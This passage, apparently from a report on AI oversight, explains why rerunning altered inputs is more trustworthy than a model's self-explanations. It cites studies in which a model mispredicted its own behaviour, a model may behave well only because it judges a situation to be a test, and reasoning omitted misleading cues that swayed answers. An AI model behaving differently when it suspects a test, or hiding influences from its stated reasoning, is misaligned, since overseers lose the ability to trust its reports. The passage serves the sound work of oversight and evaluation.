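### Running the altered input

Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone with access to a model can find out what it would do in a particular case by running it. An overseer who can run the altered input in a fresh context should do so, and should trust the result over any explanation, including a counterfactual that the model wrote about itself.

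Asking the model what it would do can't replace testing its behaviour. Zeng and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 how likely it was to use any of a list of built-in functions when writing a certain program. Its estimate was 92 per cent, on the grounds that the standard solution uses one of them, max(). It used a listed function in one of five attempts. The estimate was based on what programmers normally do, which was a poor guide to the model's own behaviour.

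The change from 26 errors in 30 answers to 1 in 30 is unmistakable, but an overseer needs more runs to detect a smaller effect. If a behaviour doesn't appear in 30 answers, its true rate could still be nearly 10 per cent. An overseer needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing something that happens once in 1,000 answers. The edit should change only one thing, and is worth trying in more than one wording because some behaviour shifts with trivial changes in phrasing.

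An explanation can still suggest which edits to try, although such ideas are usually easy to find. Karvonen and colleagues described four odd behaviours to two older Claude models without giving the causes, which other researchers had found with an interpretability tool. For every behaviour, each model named the right cause within its first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts. The reruns are for the harder part, telling the right guess from the wrong ones. At one to two dollars, plus the cost of running the model under study, a full CHIVE investigation is cheap for a disputed loan but expensive for every message a chatbot sends.

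Some overseers can't run the model. A rejected loan applicant has no access to it, and an auditor examining last year's decisions may find that the lender has since replaced it, unless the law or a contract required the lender to keep a copy. Rerunning an agent may send a second payment or email unless the developer has built a safe copy of the agent's environment. Zeng and colleagues restarted conversations from a chosen point and used another language model to simulate the user and the tools' replies, but the result depends partly on how accurate the simulation is.

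Editing the prompt cannot clearly answer some questions about a model's behaviour. For example, an overseer may suspect that a model behaved well only because it classified the situation as a test. Removing the signs of a test from the prompt also changes many other things, and the model may still classify the situation as one. The only evidence left may then come from interpretability tools and the model's own explanation. Both have failed in cases that researchers could check, which is a reason to give them little weight.

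When there are too many decisions to rerun, a program can search the model's reasoning for specific influences. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added misleading sentences to medical questions, such as a claim that most doctors favour a particular wrong answer. When Qwen3-8B gave the suggested answer, its reasoning did not mention the added sentence in only 6 per cent of cases. After the researchers trained the model to reason very briefly, that rose to 40 per cent. An overseer who relies on such monitoring should rerun a random sample of decisions without the suspected influence, to estimate how many cases the monitor misses.
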